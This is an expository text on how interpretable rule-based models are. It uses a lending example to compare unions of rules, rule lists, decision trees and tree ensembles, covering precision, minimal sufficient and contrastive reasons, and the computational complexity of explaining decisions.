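Suppose two approval rules each covered 100 past borrowers, 90 of whom repaid, so each rule has a precision of 90 per cent. If 80 of the borrowers who repaid satisfy both rules, and nobody else does, the union of the rules covers 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 borrowers, of whom 90 + 90 − 80 = 100 repaid. Its precision is 100/120, or 83 per cent. Precision falls because the rules overlap only on borrowers who repaid, so the union includes all 20 failures but the 80 shared successes only once.

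With ten such rules that all share the same 80 borrowers, each rule brings in 20 borrowers of its own, and only 10 of those repaid:

precision = (80 + 10 × 10) / (80 + 10 × 20) = 180/280 ≈ 64%

When rules share their errors, combining them can increase accuracy. Suppose ten rules predict repayment, and all cover the same 10 borrowers who failed to repay, but each covers a different 90 who did repay. Together, the rules are right about 900 of 910 borrowers, or 99 per cent. A reader who sees only that each rule is marked "90 per cent" can't tell whether the combined rules are more or less accurate than that.

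The first pattern seems likely when many rules pick out the same obviously good borrowers but make different mistakes about less obvious ones. The second could happen when a few borrowers look good on every recorded feature but later fall ill or lose their jobs.

Some learning programs would detect the problem with the first collection. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* explains that a common approach removes the cases a rule covers before looking for the next rule. A program that does this would score the second rule on its 20 remaining borrowers, only half of whom repaid. A program that scores every rule on all the data would calculate 90 per cent for each rule.

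The way a program counts errors also matters. Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, count a wrongly approved case once for every rule that covers it, because correcting the error would require removing all of those rules. By this count, both collections of ten rules have 100 errors. But the first wrongly approves 100 borrowers and the second only 10, so the count is a better measure of how much work it would take to repair the rules than of how often the lender is wrong.

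A related problem arose in early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. These rules were attractive partly because engineers could add or delete one without rewriting the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper that dates from the 1980s, accept this but deny that the rules' meanings are equally independent. New rules can't affect whether a certain rule is true, except by contradicting it, but the strength of an uncertain rule can depend on what else is known. For example, a ringing burglar alarm is evidence of a burglary, but much weaker evidence once the radio has reported an earthquake that could have set it off.

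The same applies to a rule's precision, which is an average over everyone the rule covers. If 90 per cent of people with high incomes and clean records repay, the share could be higher or lower among those who also satisfy the savings rule. A reader can't calculate that share from the two rules' precisions.

### Why a refusal takes more explaining than an approval

The lender can explain an approval with two facts, such as a high income and no missed payments. These facts form a sufficient reason, meaning that they guarantee the outcome whatever the applicant's other features are. An applicant is refused only if every rule fails, so a sufficient reason for refusal needs one failed condition from each rule. Low income, low savings and no guarantor would be enough, and so would a missed payment, a new job and a large loan. Each of the three rules has two conditions that could fail, so there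 are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 minimal reasons for refusal, each with three facts.

A refused applicant who fails just one condition of each rule has only one of the eight minimal reasons, while an applicant who fails all six conditions has all eight.

| Rules in which the applicant fails both conditions | Kinds of refused applicant | Minimal reasons for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 |
| One | 12 | 2 |
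| Two | 6 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 8 |

Suppose the lender had ten rules of three conditions each, on 30 separate features. Explaining an approval would take three facts, while explaining a refusal would take ten. There would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 minimal reasons for refusal, and on average about 219 of them would apply to each kind of refused applicant. The lender could accurately give different reasons to two applicants in identical circumstances, but they might then think it had treated them differently.

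A refused applicant may instead want to know what would change the decision. A contrastive reason is a minimal set of features whose change can reverse the outcome. An applicant who fails all six conditions has three of these, because satisfying both conditions of any one rule would be enough for approval. According to Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, every minimal sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every contrastive reason, and leaves out any feature it doesn't need for this. Each minimal sufficient reason for this refusal contains one of the two conditions from each of the three rules, so there are eight in total.

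The same asymmetry appears in a marketing model from *BoolXLLM* (Cheng, Kadıoğlu and Wang, 2026). The model predicts that a bank customer will subscribe to a product if a phone call lasts more than 550 seconds, the bank last contacted the customer within 100 days, or the month is March. A language model used this formula to explain the prediction for one customer, attributing it to recent contact. That fact alone is enough for a positive prediction, but an explanation of a negative one would have to mention a short call, no recent contact and a month other than March.

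Refusals can be simpler to explain when rules share features, as they often do. If all three of the lender's rules required a clean record, one missed payment would be enough to explain a refusal. The only other minimal reason would be failing all three of the remaining conditions. A minimal reason therefore never needs more facts than there are rules, and it needs that many only if the rules share no failed condition.

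In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) avoid the problem by learning rules for both outcomes. In an example with eight items, one rule with two conditions is enough to identify the positive items. They add two rules with one condition each for the negative items, so every prediction has a short explanation.

The lender could do the same, but it would have to print all eight minimal reasons as refusal rules, adding 24 conditions to the six needed to state the policy.

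Yu and colleagues also argue that the length of rules matters more than their number, because a single rule explains each prediction. They expect five rules of 20 conditions to be easier to understand than three rules of 100. That seems right if every outcome has its own rules. But if the rules cover only approvals and share no features, explaining a refusal requires one unmet condition from each rule. That is five facts for the five shorter rules and three for the three longer ones. Adding rules therefore makes refusals harder to explain, even when it makes approvals easier.

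### From one box to many

A single rule covers one box with fixed sides. A union of rules covers several boxes, which may overlap, and where its edge lies on one feature can depend on the others. Suppose the lender records amounts of money and approves anyone who meets either of these rules:

- income above 40,000 and savings above 5,000;
- income above 15,000 and savings above 20,000.

Someone with savings of 10,000 needs an income above 40,000, but someone with savings of 25,000 needs only 15,000. The required income depends on savings, just as it depended on missed payments in the earlier weighted score. On a graph, the boundary has a step. Adding more rules adds more steps, and with enough of them the boundary can come close to a sloping line. The union then behaves much like a weighted sum but doesn't have a weighted sum's short formula.

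The boxes can also have gaps between them. A lender might approve anyone earning more than 60,000 and, under a separate scheme, anyone earning less than 20,000 who has a guarantor. A person with a guarantor who earns 18,000 qualifies, stops qualifying after a rise to 30,000, and qualifies again at 65,000. Each rule has only one income threshold and seems reasonable alone, but a reader must compare them to see the gap. This can't happen under the original lending policy, because each of its conditions requires a strength, and an applicant can't lose approval by gaining one.

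*CFIRE (2025)* presents a method for explaining black-box models with unions of boxes and describes these explanations as "undoubtedly easy for domain experts to interpret" if they have few rules and few conditions per rule. This is reasonable for someone who only needs to check whether a case falls in one of the boxes, but less obvious for someone who wants to know the shape of the whole region, since even two boxes can create a step or a gap.

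Zhang and Gionis consider separate boxes ideal because it is then clear which rule each case belongs to. Separate boxes would also let a reader add up coverages, but removing the overlaps can make the rules much longer. The lender could keep the income rule as it is and split the savings rule into two parts, one for people with a low income and one for people with a high income and a missed payment. The guarantor rule would then need four parts. The seven coverages add up to 16 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 37, but the policy now has seven rules with 29 conditions instead of three rules with six.

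### Simple ideas that need many rules

Some policies are easy to describe in a sentence but take many rules to express. Suppose a lender checks five criteria and approves anyone who meets at least three. Each rule has to name three criteria, and there are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose three from five, so the policy needs ten rules with three conditions each.

No other choice of rules would reduce this number. Two applicants who each have exactly three good points, but not the same three, share at most two. A rule that covers both applicants can require only good points they share, so it also covers someone who has just those shared points, whom the lender should refuse. Each of the ten possible sets of three good points therefore needs its own rule.

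In *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023) use this example to show that decision trees have the same difficulty. The tree they trained on it contains 19 questions. Each path ends once three good points are found to be present or three are found to be missing, which gives ten paths to approval and ten to refusal. Six of the ten paths to approval have five conditions, so most are longer than the rules they replace.

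The number of rules grows quickly with the number of features. "At least five of nine" takes 126 rules, and "at least eight of fifteen" takes 6,435. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, describe lists of more than about ten rules as surprisingly daunting, and say that finding the rules that share certain conditions is already hard with more than a handful. They give no measurements, but their observation suggests that few readers would recognise "at least five of nine" in a list of 126 rules.

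Counting rules like these are common in practice. Rosenberg and colleagues have checklists in mind, such as a diagnosis that requires a minimum number of symptoms. Neural networks are similar, since many different combinations of inputs can activate the same neuron. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks (2020)* warns that adding a rule for every such combination would turn the network into a large lookup table, so it uses rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions" instead. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly allow "at least three of" as a single operator, which reduces the ten rules to one line.

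A policy that approves applicants with an odd number of good points is even harder to write as a union. Every rule has to mention all five features, because changing any one of them switches the count between odd and even. Each rule therefore covers only one of the 32 kinds of applicant. Half of those kinds have an odd number of good points, so the lender needs 16 rules of five conditions each. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean (2026)* contains a computer-checked proof that, with n features, the union needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules, each with n conditions, which comes to 512 rules for ten features.

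This is a weaker objection to rules than the checklist example, because few real decisions depend on whether a number is odd, and Shepard's participants found this type of concept the hardest of the six to learn. But it shows that a policy can have a one-line description even when the shortest union of rules that expresses it lists every case it approves.

Sometimes a policy is long only because it is written in terms of the outcome that takes more rules to describe. Suppose a lender refuses people who have both a low income and a missed payment, both low savings and a new job, or both no guarantor and a large loan, and approves everyone else. Three short rules describe the refusals, but describing the approvals takes eight rules of three conditions each. *A Multi-Objective Anytime Rule Mining System to Ease Iterative Feedback (2018)* therefore allows a list of rules followed by "except"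 and a second list. This lender's policy would then be "approve everyone, except" followed by the three refusal rules. Exceptions don't help much when approval requires "at least three of five" good points, because describing the refusals also takes ten rules, one for each set of three good points an applicant could lack.

### When rules disagree

Rules for different outcomes can conflict, as happened earlier when we gave the lender a rule refusing anyone with a missed payment and a large loan. The new rule covers 16 kinds of applicant, and 4 of them also satisfy the savings rule. None of the 16 satisfies the income rule, which requires a clean record, or the guarantor rule, which requires a small loan.

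If refusal takes priority when rules conflict, the lender approves 33 kinds of applicant instead of 37. If approval takes priority, the new rule changes nothing, because the lender already refused the other 12 kinds by default. The same four rules can therefore describe two different policies, and a reader can't tell which one applies without knowing which decision takes priority.

Programs break ties in various ways. Lakkaraju and colleagues use the rule with the highest F1 score on the training data, while Zhang and Gionis suggest choosing the most accurate rule. F1 combines a rule's precision with its recall, the share of all cases with the predicted outcome that the rule covers:

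F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid. The savings rule covered 300 borrowers, of whom 255 repaid, so its precision is 85 per cent, its recall is 36 per cent and its F1 score is 0.51. The refusal rule covered 100 borrowers, of whom 90 failed to repay, so its precision is 90 per cent, its recall is 30 per cent and its F1 score is 0.45. An applicant who satisfies both rules gets the loan if the lender ranks the rules by F1 score, but is refused if it ranks them by precision. New data could also reverse either ranking and change the applicant's outcome, even if the rules stay the same.

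Two rules can conflict by giving different probabilities for the same outcome. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* gives the example of a flight that leaves a large hub airport on a snowy December evening. One rule estimates a 72 per cent chance of delay for winter flights in snow, and another estimates 35 per cent for evening flights from large hubs. If the program ranks the first rule higher, the second applies "unless a higher-ranked overlapping rule applies". The printed rule doesn't include this exception, so a reader has to find the other rule and know how the program ranks the two.

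Hidden exceptions make it harder to explain a decision correctly. In *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification*, Yang and van Leeuwen (2022) imagine a program that diagnoses flu because a patient has a fever. If a higher-ranked rule diagnoses dysentery from blood in the stool, the explanation also has to include the fact that this patient has no blood in the stool. Otherwise, someone could conclude that the program diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever.

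The lender has the same problem whichever way it breaks ties. If refusal takes priority, high savings and two years in the job no longer guarantee approval, and a correct explanation of an approval must also include either no missed payments or a small loan. If approval takes priority, a missed payment and a large loan no longer guarantee refusal, and a correct explanation of a refusal must also include either low savings or less than two years in the job.

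Designers can look for rules that rarely conflict, but checking them against past data does not rule out conflicts in new cases. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that Lakkaraju and colleagues measure overlap only on the cases in the dataset. For example, the savings and refusal rules conflict for a borrower with a missed payment, a large loan, high savings and two years in the job. If the dataset had no such borrower, the check would miss this conflict.

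A rule set with rules for both outcomes still needs a default. The lender's four rules cover 37 + 16 − 4 = 49 kinds of applicant, which leaves 15 that no rule covers. One of these is an applicant with a clean record and a small loan but no other good points.

### What one rule can still answer

A single rule in a union can still explain a positive decision if no other rule can override it. *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming (2026)* describes each conjunction in a union as a sufficient condition for the positive class.

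The income rule can also show some refused applicants how to get a loan. Someone with a low income and a clean record would qualify by earning more. But failing that rule alone isn't why the lender refused them, since they must also have failed the savings and guarantor rules. The income rule also can't show whether there is an easier way to qualify, such as asking for a smaller loan when they already have a guarantor.

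An approved applicant who wants to know what else counts toward approval has a similar problem. Of the 16 kinds of applicant that the income rule covers, 7 also satisfy another rule and would keep the loan if their income fell, but the income rule alone isn't enough to identify them.

A reader who knows only this rule also has little idea how often the lender approves people. The rule covers a quarter of the possible kinds of applicant, so the lender approves at least that many, but the other rules could raise the share to as much as 100 per cent.

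## How hard is it to work out what a whole rule set does?

Suppose the lender sends an application to a manager for review whenever at least one of these rules fires:

- high income and a large loan;
- low income and a guarantor;
- a small loan;
- no guarantor.

A clerk can check any of these rules at a glance. But together they send every application to the manager, which nobody could tell from any one of them. To escape the last two rules, an applicant needs a large loan and a guarantor. The first rule then catches the applicant if their income is high, and the second catches them if it is low. With x for high income, y for a large loan and z for a guarantor, the union is

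(x ∧ y) ∨ (¬x ∧ z) ∨ ¬y ∨ ¬z,

which is true whatever x, y and z are. All four rules are necessary for this. The three facts combine in eight ways, and if the lender deletes any one of the rules, exactly one of the eight kinds of applicant escapes review.

Most people could work out what a set of four rules does with a little patience. With hundreds of rules, this can be hard even for a computer, which makes the decisions harder to explain.

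### Reasons, formally

Let M be a model and e a case. In symbols, a set of features A is a sufficient reason for the decision M(e) if

M(e′) = M(e) for every case e′ that agrees with e on A,

and a contrastive reason if

M(e′) ≠ M(e) for some case e′ that differs from e only on features in A.

A reason is minimal if it stops being a reason when we drop any feature from it. A minimal reason need not be the smallest one, as the lender's earlier rule list shows. Its first rule refuses people with a missed payment and a large loan, its second approves anyone else with high savings and two years in the job, and the default is refusal. An applicant with a missed payment, a large loan, low savings and two years in the job is refused by the first rule. The missed payment and the large loan are together a sufficient reason for the refusal, and neither is enough alone. But low savings are also a sufficient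 reason, because the only rule that approves anyone requires high savings. A reader who stopped at the rule that fired would miss this shorter reason. To get the loan, the applicant would need high savings and either a clean record or a smaller loan, so there are two minimal contrastive reasons. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) has an example with the same structure.

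Under the four review rules, no fact about the applicant makes any difference, so the only minimal sufficient reason for a review is the empty set, and there is no contrastive reason. A clerk could still tell an applicant that the manager is reviewing the case because of a high income and a large loan. Those facts guarantee a review, but any other facts about the applicant would too.

### Measuring interpretability by computing effort

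Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proposed comparing models by how much computing it takes to answer questions about their decisions. They imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. The editor might give a rejected author a contrastive reason, such as that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough. The editor might instead give a sufficient reason, such as that the program rejects any paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. The editor could also say that the program accepts only one in 20 papers that do not cite the journal. Working out this last answer requires counting cases, and so does finding a model's coverage when all kinds of case are equally common.

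On this approach, one kind of model is more interpretable than another for a given task if the task falls into an easier class of problems:

- Polynomial time, or P, contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square.
- NP contains yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does any applicant escape review?" is one, because a single such applicant proves it.
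- Co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" has such evidence. "Do these rules always fire?" is one, because a single applicant who escapes proves that they don't.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions, such as how many kinds of applicant the lender approves.

A problem is hard for a class of problems if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

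| Task | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the outcome | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | co-NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Complete for a class above NP |
| Count the cases with a positive outcome | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class above NP covers problems with one search inside another. Here the computer searches for a set of facts and, for each candidate set, checks that no case with those facts gets a different outcome. Networks turn out harder to explain than trees on every task, which fits the common view. Neither trees nor weighted sums are easier overall, since each is easier on one task.

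These comparisons assume that P and NP are different. Most researchers believe this, but nobody had proved it by late November 2026 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue on 23 November. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) calls this analogue a longstanding "warmup" for the main problem.

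### From two conditions to three

Ordyniak and colleagues extended this approach to rule sets and rule lists. They proved that finding a minimal sufficient reason is co-NP-hard even if no rule has more than three conditions.

The proof reduces the problem of telling whether a union of rules always fires to that of finding a minimal sufficient reason. It starts with any union of rules with up to three conditions each, and an applicant for whom every feature is "no". If no rule fires for this applicant, the union doesn't always fire. If some rule does fire, a minimal sufficient reason for the outcome is the empty set when the union always fires, and contains at least one fact when it doesn't. A fast way to find minimal reasons would therefore be a fast way to tell whether any such union always fires, a problem known to be co-NP-hard.

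Some reasons are still easy to find despite this result. If all the rules predict the same outcome, the conditions of any rule that fires are a sufficient reason for that outcome. But it can be hard to tell whether all of those conditions are needed. In the review example, both facts in "high income and a large loan" are unnecessary, and a reader has to consider the other three rules to discover this.

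With at most two conditions per rule, the always-fires question is easy, because a search for an applicant who escapes never has to guess. In the review example, escaping the one-condition rules requires a large loan and a guarantor. Escaping the other two rules means that

large loan → low income → no guarantor,

which contradicts the need for a guarantor, so nobody escapes. In general, once an applicant meets one condition of a two-condition rule, they can escape it only by failing the other. The computer can suppose that some fact is true and follow the chain of consequences. If they contradict each other, it supposes the opposite, and if that also fails, no applicant escapes. If there is no contradiction, it can keep all the facts in the chain for good, because the applicant already escapes every rule that mentions any of them. With n features, it needs to follow at most 2n chains.

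When rules have a third condition, the computer has to make choices. Suppose a rule requires a high income, a large loan and a guarantor. It doesn't apply to an applicant with a high income if the loan is small or there is no guarantor. The computer has to try one of these possibilities first, and may process many more rules before it reaches a conflict and has to try the other. Thirty such choices allow 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. Good programs avoid examining most of them, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth for every set of rules.

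The lender's original approval rules have two conditions each, so a computer can quickly find a minimal reason for any of the lender's decisions. It starts with all six facts about the applicant and goes through them in turn, dropping each one if the rest still guarantee the outcome. Finding the smallest reason can be harder. When rules share features, one fact about a refused applicant may explain why several rules fail. Choosing the fewest facts that together explain why every rule fails is a well-known NP-hard problem, which Ordyniak and colleagues use in another of their proofs.

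### Fewer rules, smaller changes, or a tree

Limiting the number of rules helps much more than limiting their length. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding even the smallest reasons of either kind is then fixed-parameter tractable, which means that the explosive growth in time depends only on the number of rules. For any fixed number of rules, the time grows as a power of the total size of the set, and that power is the same whatever the number. Their proof turns the rules into a circuit that has no loops once they remove the few parts that represent whole rules, and such circuits are easy to analyse.

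The question of whether at least one rule always fires shows roughly why the number of rules matters. An applicant for whom no rule fires must fail at least one condition of every rule, so the possible combinations of failed conditions multiply with each added rule, just as the reasons for a refusal did. Ten rules with three conditions each give 59,049 combinations, which a computer can check in a moment. A hundred such rules give about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

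Short rules do help in finding small contrastive reasons. Ordyniak and colleagues give a method whose running time grows in proportion to

aᵏ × (size of the rule set)²,

where a is the length of the longest rule and k is the largest number of features the reader is willing to change. Suppose an approved applicant wants to know the smallest change that would lose them the loan. The method takes an approval rule that fires, tries breaking each of its conditions, and then does the same with any approval rule that still fires. With three conditions per rule and at most two changes, it has to try no more than 3² = 9 sequences. With 20 conditions per rule, it might have to try 400.

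Finding a contrastive reason is hard unless both the size of the change and the length of the rules are limited. If the change can be any size, the problem is NP-hard even with three conditions per rule, because solving it requires determining whether any applicant gets a different outcome. If the change must be small but the rules can be long, the problem is W[2]-hard, so a fixed-parameter method is unlikely to exist. The exponent in the running time probably has to grow with the size of the change, as it does when trying every set of k features out of n, which takes about nᵏ steps.

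Most of these explanation tasks are easier for decision trees than for rule sets, because every case follows exactly one path through a tree. A computer can test whether some facts guarantee approval by removing the branches they exclude and checking whether any path to refusal remains. It can find the smallest change that would reverse a refusal by comparing the applicant with each path to approval and picking the path with the fewest differences.

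| Task | Decision tree | Many rules, up to three conditions each | Few rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a minimal sufficient reason | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Find a minimal contrastive reason | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | Easy | Hard, unless the change is small | Easy |

"Easy" here means polynomial time for trees and fixed-parameter tractable when there are few rules. Ordyniak and colleagues call the contrast between trees and their "seemingly simpler cousins" striking. It is less surprising given that the time for each task is measured against the length of the model, and a tree can be much longer than an equivalent rule set. A tree that tests the lender's three rules one after another has 15 end points. The same kind of tree for ten rules with two conditions each, all on separate features, would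 have 2,047. Someone who converts a rule set into a tree to make it easier to explain may therefore spend most of the effort writing out the tree.

### Conditions the decision did not need

The tree described earlier, which begins with income, approves some applicants by the path "high income, a missed payment, high savings, two years in the job". High savings and two years in the job are enough for approval, whatever the applicant's income or payment history. The path includes the other two facts only because the tree tests them first. An applicant who received the whole path as an explanation might wrongly think that the missed payment counted in their favour.

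Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) show in *On Explaining Decision Trees* that a path through a decision tree can mention every feature even when two are enough to determine the decision. If the tree combines all three of the lender's rules, an applicant who qualifies only through a guarantor and a small loan may answer six questions before being approved. This happens even in trees where removing any question would change some decisions, so careless learning isn't the only cause.

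Even a small decision tree can have a path with an unnecessary condition. In one example, a tree learned from weather data predicts whether to play tennis. One path predicts play if the humidity is high and the sky is overcast, but the tree predicts play under an overcast sky whatever the humidity.

Izza and colleagues tested decision trees from two learning programs on public datasets. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in the first program's trees contained at least one unnecessary condition, compared with 46.9 per cent in the second's. On the mushroom data, the first program produced a perfectly accurate tree with 20 paths, and 80 per cent of them had unnecessary conditions. About a quarter of the conditions in those paths were unnecessary.

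Removing unnecessary conditions from a tree is quick. The computer drops a condition and checks whether the remaining ones still block every path to the opposite outcome. In the tree that begins with income, every path to refusal includes either low savings or less than two years in the job, so an applicant with high savings and at least two years in the job can't be refused. In tests by Izza and colleagues, one program averaged 0.06 seconds per tree and the other 0.29.

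Rules can have the same fault. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva turn such a tree into a rule list, and one rule has four conditions although two are enough for its prediction. These faults can be much harder to find in a large rule set. To know whether the income rule needs "no missed payments", someone has to check whether the other rules already approve every high earner who has missed a payment. This is the always-fires question for a smaller group of applicants.

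### Many tiny trees or a few large ones

Some models combine several decision trees by majority vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that these models remain hard to explain when the trees are small, if there are many of them. Even when no tree exceeds some small fixed size, checking a proposed sufficient reason is co-NP-complete, and finding the smallest change that reverses the outcome is NP-complete.

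We can rewrite the lender's policy as a vote among tiny trees. Each of the three rules becomes a tree that votes for approval when the rule fires, and we add two trees that always vote for approval. Approval needs three votes out of five, so an applicant gets the loan if at least one rule fires. The same method turns any union of short rules into a vote among tiny trees, so explaining the vote is at least as hard as explaining the union.

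A few large trees are easier to analyse than many small ones. Each applicant reaches one end point in every tree, so k trees with m end points each allow at most mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 50 end points give 125,000, while 100 trees with three end points give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For any fixed number of trees, a computer can check a sufficient reason or find the smallest change in polynomial time. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is still hard, even for a single tree. Keeping the number small doesn't help with weighted sums, because a vote between just two of them is already hard to explain.

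Bassan and colleagues suggest that designers who care about explanations should prefer fewer, deeper trees to many shallow ones. This is sensible advice if a computer will produce the explanations. It has a drawback for people who read the trees themselves, because deeper trees have longer paths, which experiments by Piltaver and colleagues and by Slack and colleagues found harder to follow.

### Does computing time matter to a reader?

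As the conflict over tree depth suggests, the time a computer needs in the worst case may have little to do with what people find difficult. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is "the" right notion of interpretability, and Bassan and colleagues distinguish computational interpretability from human understanding. Some of the results are poor guides to readability. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason for a weighted sum of 500 features by ranking the features by how strongly they support the outcome, but few people would want to do this by hand. None of these papers tested whether readers struggle with the tasks that are hard for computers.

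Computers also handle rule lists well in practice. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 rule lists, each with 6 to 2,055 rules, on 72 datasets. They analysed the lists with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. To test whether some facts guarantee a decision, the solver searches for a case with the same facts but a different decision. If there is no such case, the guarantee holds.

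With a limit of 1,800 seconds per list on an ordinary laptop, the solver found every minimal sufficient and contrastive reason for every case in the data, for all 360 lists. The largest formula had nearly four million clauses. Most cases had only one minimal sufficient reason, so these lists were far from the worst that the theory allows. This is good evidence that computing time need not prevent anyone from explaining a learned rule list, even one much longer than people would want to read.

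The solver's success is weaker evidence of whether people can understand the lists. Sufficient reasons could be long, averaging almost 16 features for some lists, although contrastive reasons never averaged more than 2.8. Even when a reason is short, the reader has to trust the solver that no other rule matters, or check the whole list. Solvers can also explain models that nobody would call readable, such as boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many trees. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva compare their results with earlier work that used a similar method on boosted trees. If a reader needs a solver to explain a rule list, having readable rules gives the list less of an advantage over such models.

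The hardness results also apply to any step-by-step method a person might use, because a computer could follow the same steps. So unless P equals NP, no such method can quickly show what a set of short rules does as a whole in every case, even if it reads the rules one at a time and combines the answers. People may still understand particular sets, for example by noticing that ten rules amount to "at least three of five".

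The theory may understate how hard small rule sets are for a person to work out. It classes problems with few rules as tractable because a computer can handle thousands of combinations. With ten rules of three conditions each, the simple method above could require 59,049 checks, which would take a person more than 16 hours at one check per second without a break.

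## Which ways of arranging and limiting rules keep a rule set readable?

Designers can make a rule set easier to use without changing its predictions, for example by ordering the rules or putting them in a table. They can also make the learning program produce a smaller rule set, which is often somewhat less accurate.

### Putting the rules in order

Suppose the lender arranges its refusal rule and its three approval rules as a list:

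1. if there is a missed payment and the loan is large, refuse;
2. else if savings are high and the applicant has two years in the job, approve;
3. else if income is high and there are no missed payments, approve;
4. else if there is a guarantor and the loan is small, approve;
5. else refuse.

Ordering the rules prevents clashes and saves words. In an unordered set, the savings rule would have to exclude people with both a missed payment and a large loan, which would split it into two rules: "high savings, two years in the job and no missed payments" and "high savings, two years in the job and a small loan".

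The drawback is that later rules have unwritten conditions. In full, the fourth rule decides a case when

guarantor ∧ small loan ∧ ¬(missed payment ∧ large loan) ∧ ¬(high savings ∧ two years in job) ∧ ¬(high income ∧ no missed payments).

Here, a reader who only wants to know who gets a loan can ignore all three additions, because the first rule can't apply to a small loan and the second and third rules also lead to approval. Only earlier rules with a different outcome can change the decision, but a long list may have many of them. Suppose the tenth rule approves, five of the nine rules before it refuse, and every rule has two conditions on features that no other rule uses. The tenth rule then guarantees approval only if the applicant also fails a condition of each of the five refusal rules, so a full explanation needs seven facts instead of two.

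The tenth rule also decides few cases. If each rule catches a quarter of the applicants who reach it, only 7.5 per cent (0.75⁹) reach the tenth. That rule then decides less than 2 per cent of all applications, although it would cover a quarter of them on its own.

When each rule in a list gives a probability, all the earlier rules matter, whatever they predict. *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for learning short lists, in which the user sets the expected number of rules and of conditions per rule. One of its lists estimates passengers' chances of surviving the sinking of the Titanic. It gives men a 21 per cent chance, then third-class passengers 44 per cent, then first-class passengers 96 per cent, and everyone else 88 per cent. The method estimates each figure only from people the earlier rules didn't cover,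 so the 96 per cent applies to women and children in first class. A reader who applied it to a first-class man would overstate the list's estimate for him by 75 percentage points.

Lakkaraju and colleagues count these unwritten conditions when they measure a list. They define the length of a rule as the number of conditions in it and in all the rules above it, so ten rules with two conditions each have an average length of 11. This is a reasonable measure of the work of understanding a late rule, but it can make a list seem longer than it is on the page. In the two medical models they print side by side, the list has 10 conditions and the unordered set has 18.

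### Trees and tables

A decision tree also prevents clashes, but it has to repeat checks. In a tree that applies the lender's income, savings and guarantor rules in turn, the income check appears once, the savings check twice and the guarantor check four times. The tree's 15 paths contain 65 conditions, compared with six in the original policy. But it gives every refused applicant a path that leads to the refusal, which the three approval rules don't.

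A decision table lists combinations of facts and shows which rules apply to each. This one contains only the savings rule and the refusal rule:

| | Missed payment, large loan | Missed payment, small loan | Clean record, large loan | Clean record, small loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High savings, two years in job | Clash | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| High savings, new job | Refuse | No rule | No rule | No rule |
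| Low savings, two years in job | Refuse | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Low savings, new job | Refuse | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Neither rule refers to the other, but the table immediately shows one clash and nine gaps. Wets, Vanthienen and colleagues similarly used decision tables to verify patterns extracted from data. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues apply them to credit scoring in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*.

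The weakness of tables is their size. Each new yes/no feature doubles the number of cells, so the lender's six facts need 64 cells and ten facts would need 1,024. Merging identical rows and columns helps when the rules are simple. This table's last three rows are identical to each other, and its last three columns are too, so it could shrink to four cells.

### Choosing rules that rarely overlap

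Lakkaraju and colleagues kept their rules unordered and tried to prevent clashes during learning. Their program first collects candidate rules that cover enough of the data, then looks for the selection with the highest score:

score = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + … + λ₇f₇

Each f measures one desirable property, and its weight λ sets how much that property counts. To illustrate the terms, we can treat the 64 kinds of applicant as the data and the lender's original policy as the correct answers, then add the refusal rule.

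| Term | What the program prefers | Three approval rules | With the refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | Fewer rules | 3 | 4 |
| f₂ | Fewer conditions in total | 6 | 8 |
| f₃ | Fewer cases shared by rules with the same outcome | 12 | 12 |
| f₄ | Fewer cases shared by rules with different outcomes | 0 | 4 |
| f₅ | More outcomes with a rule of their own | 1 | 2 |
| f₆ | Fewer cases covered by a rule that is wrong about them | 0 | 4 |
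| f₇ | More cases covered by a rule that is right about them | 37 | 49 |

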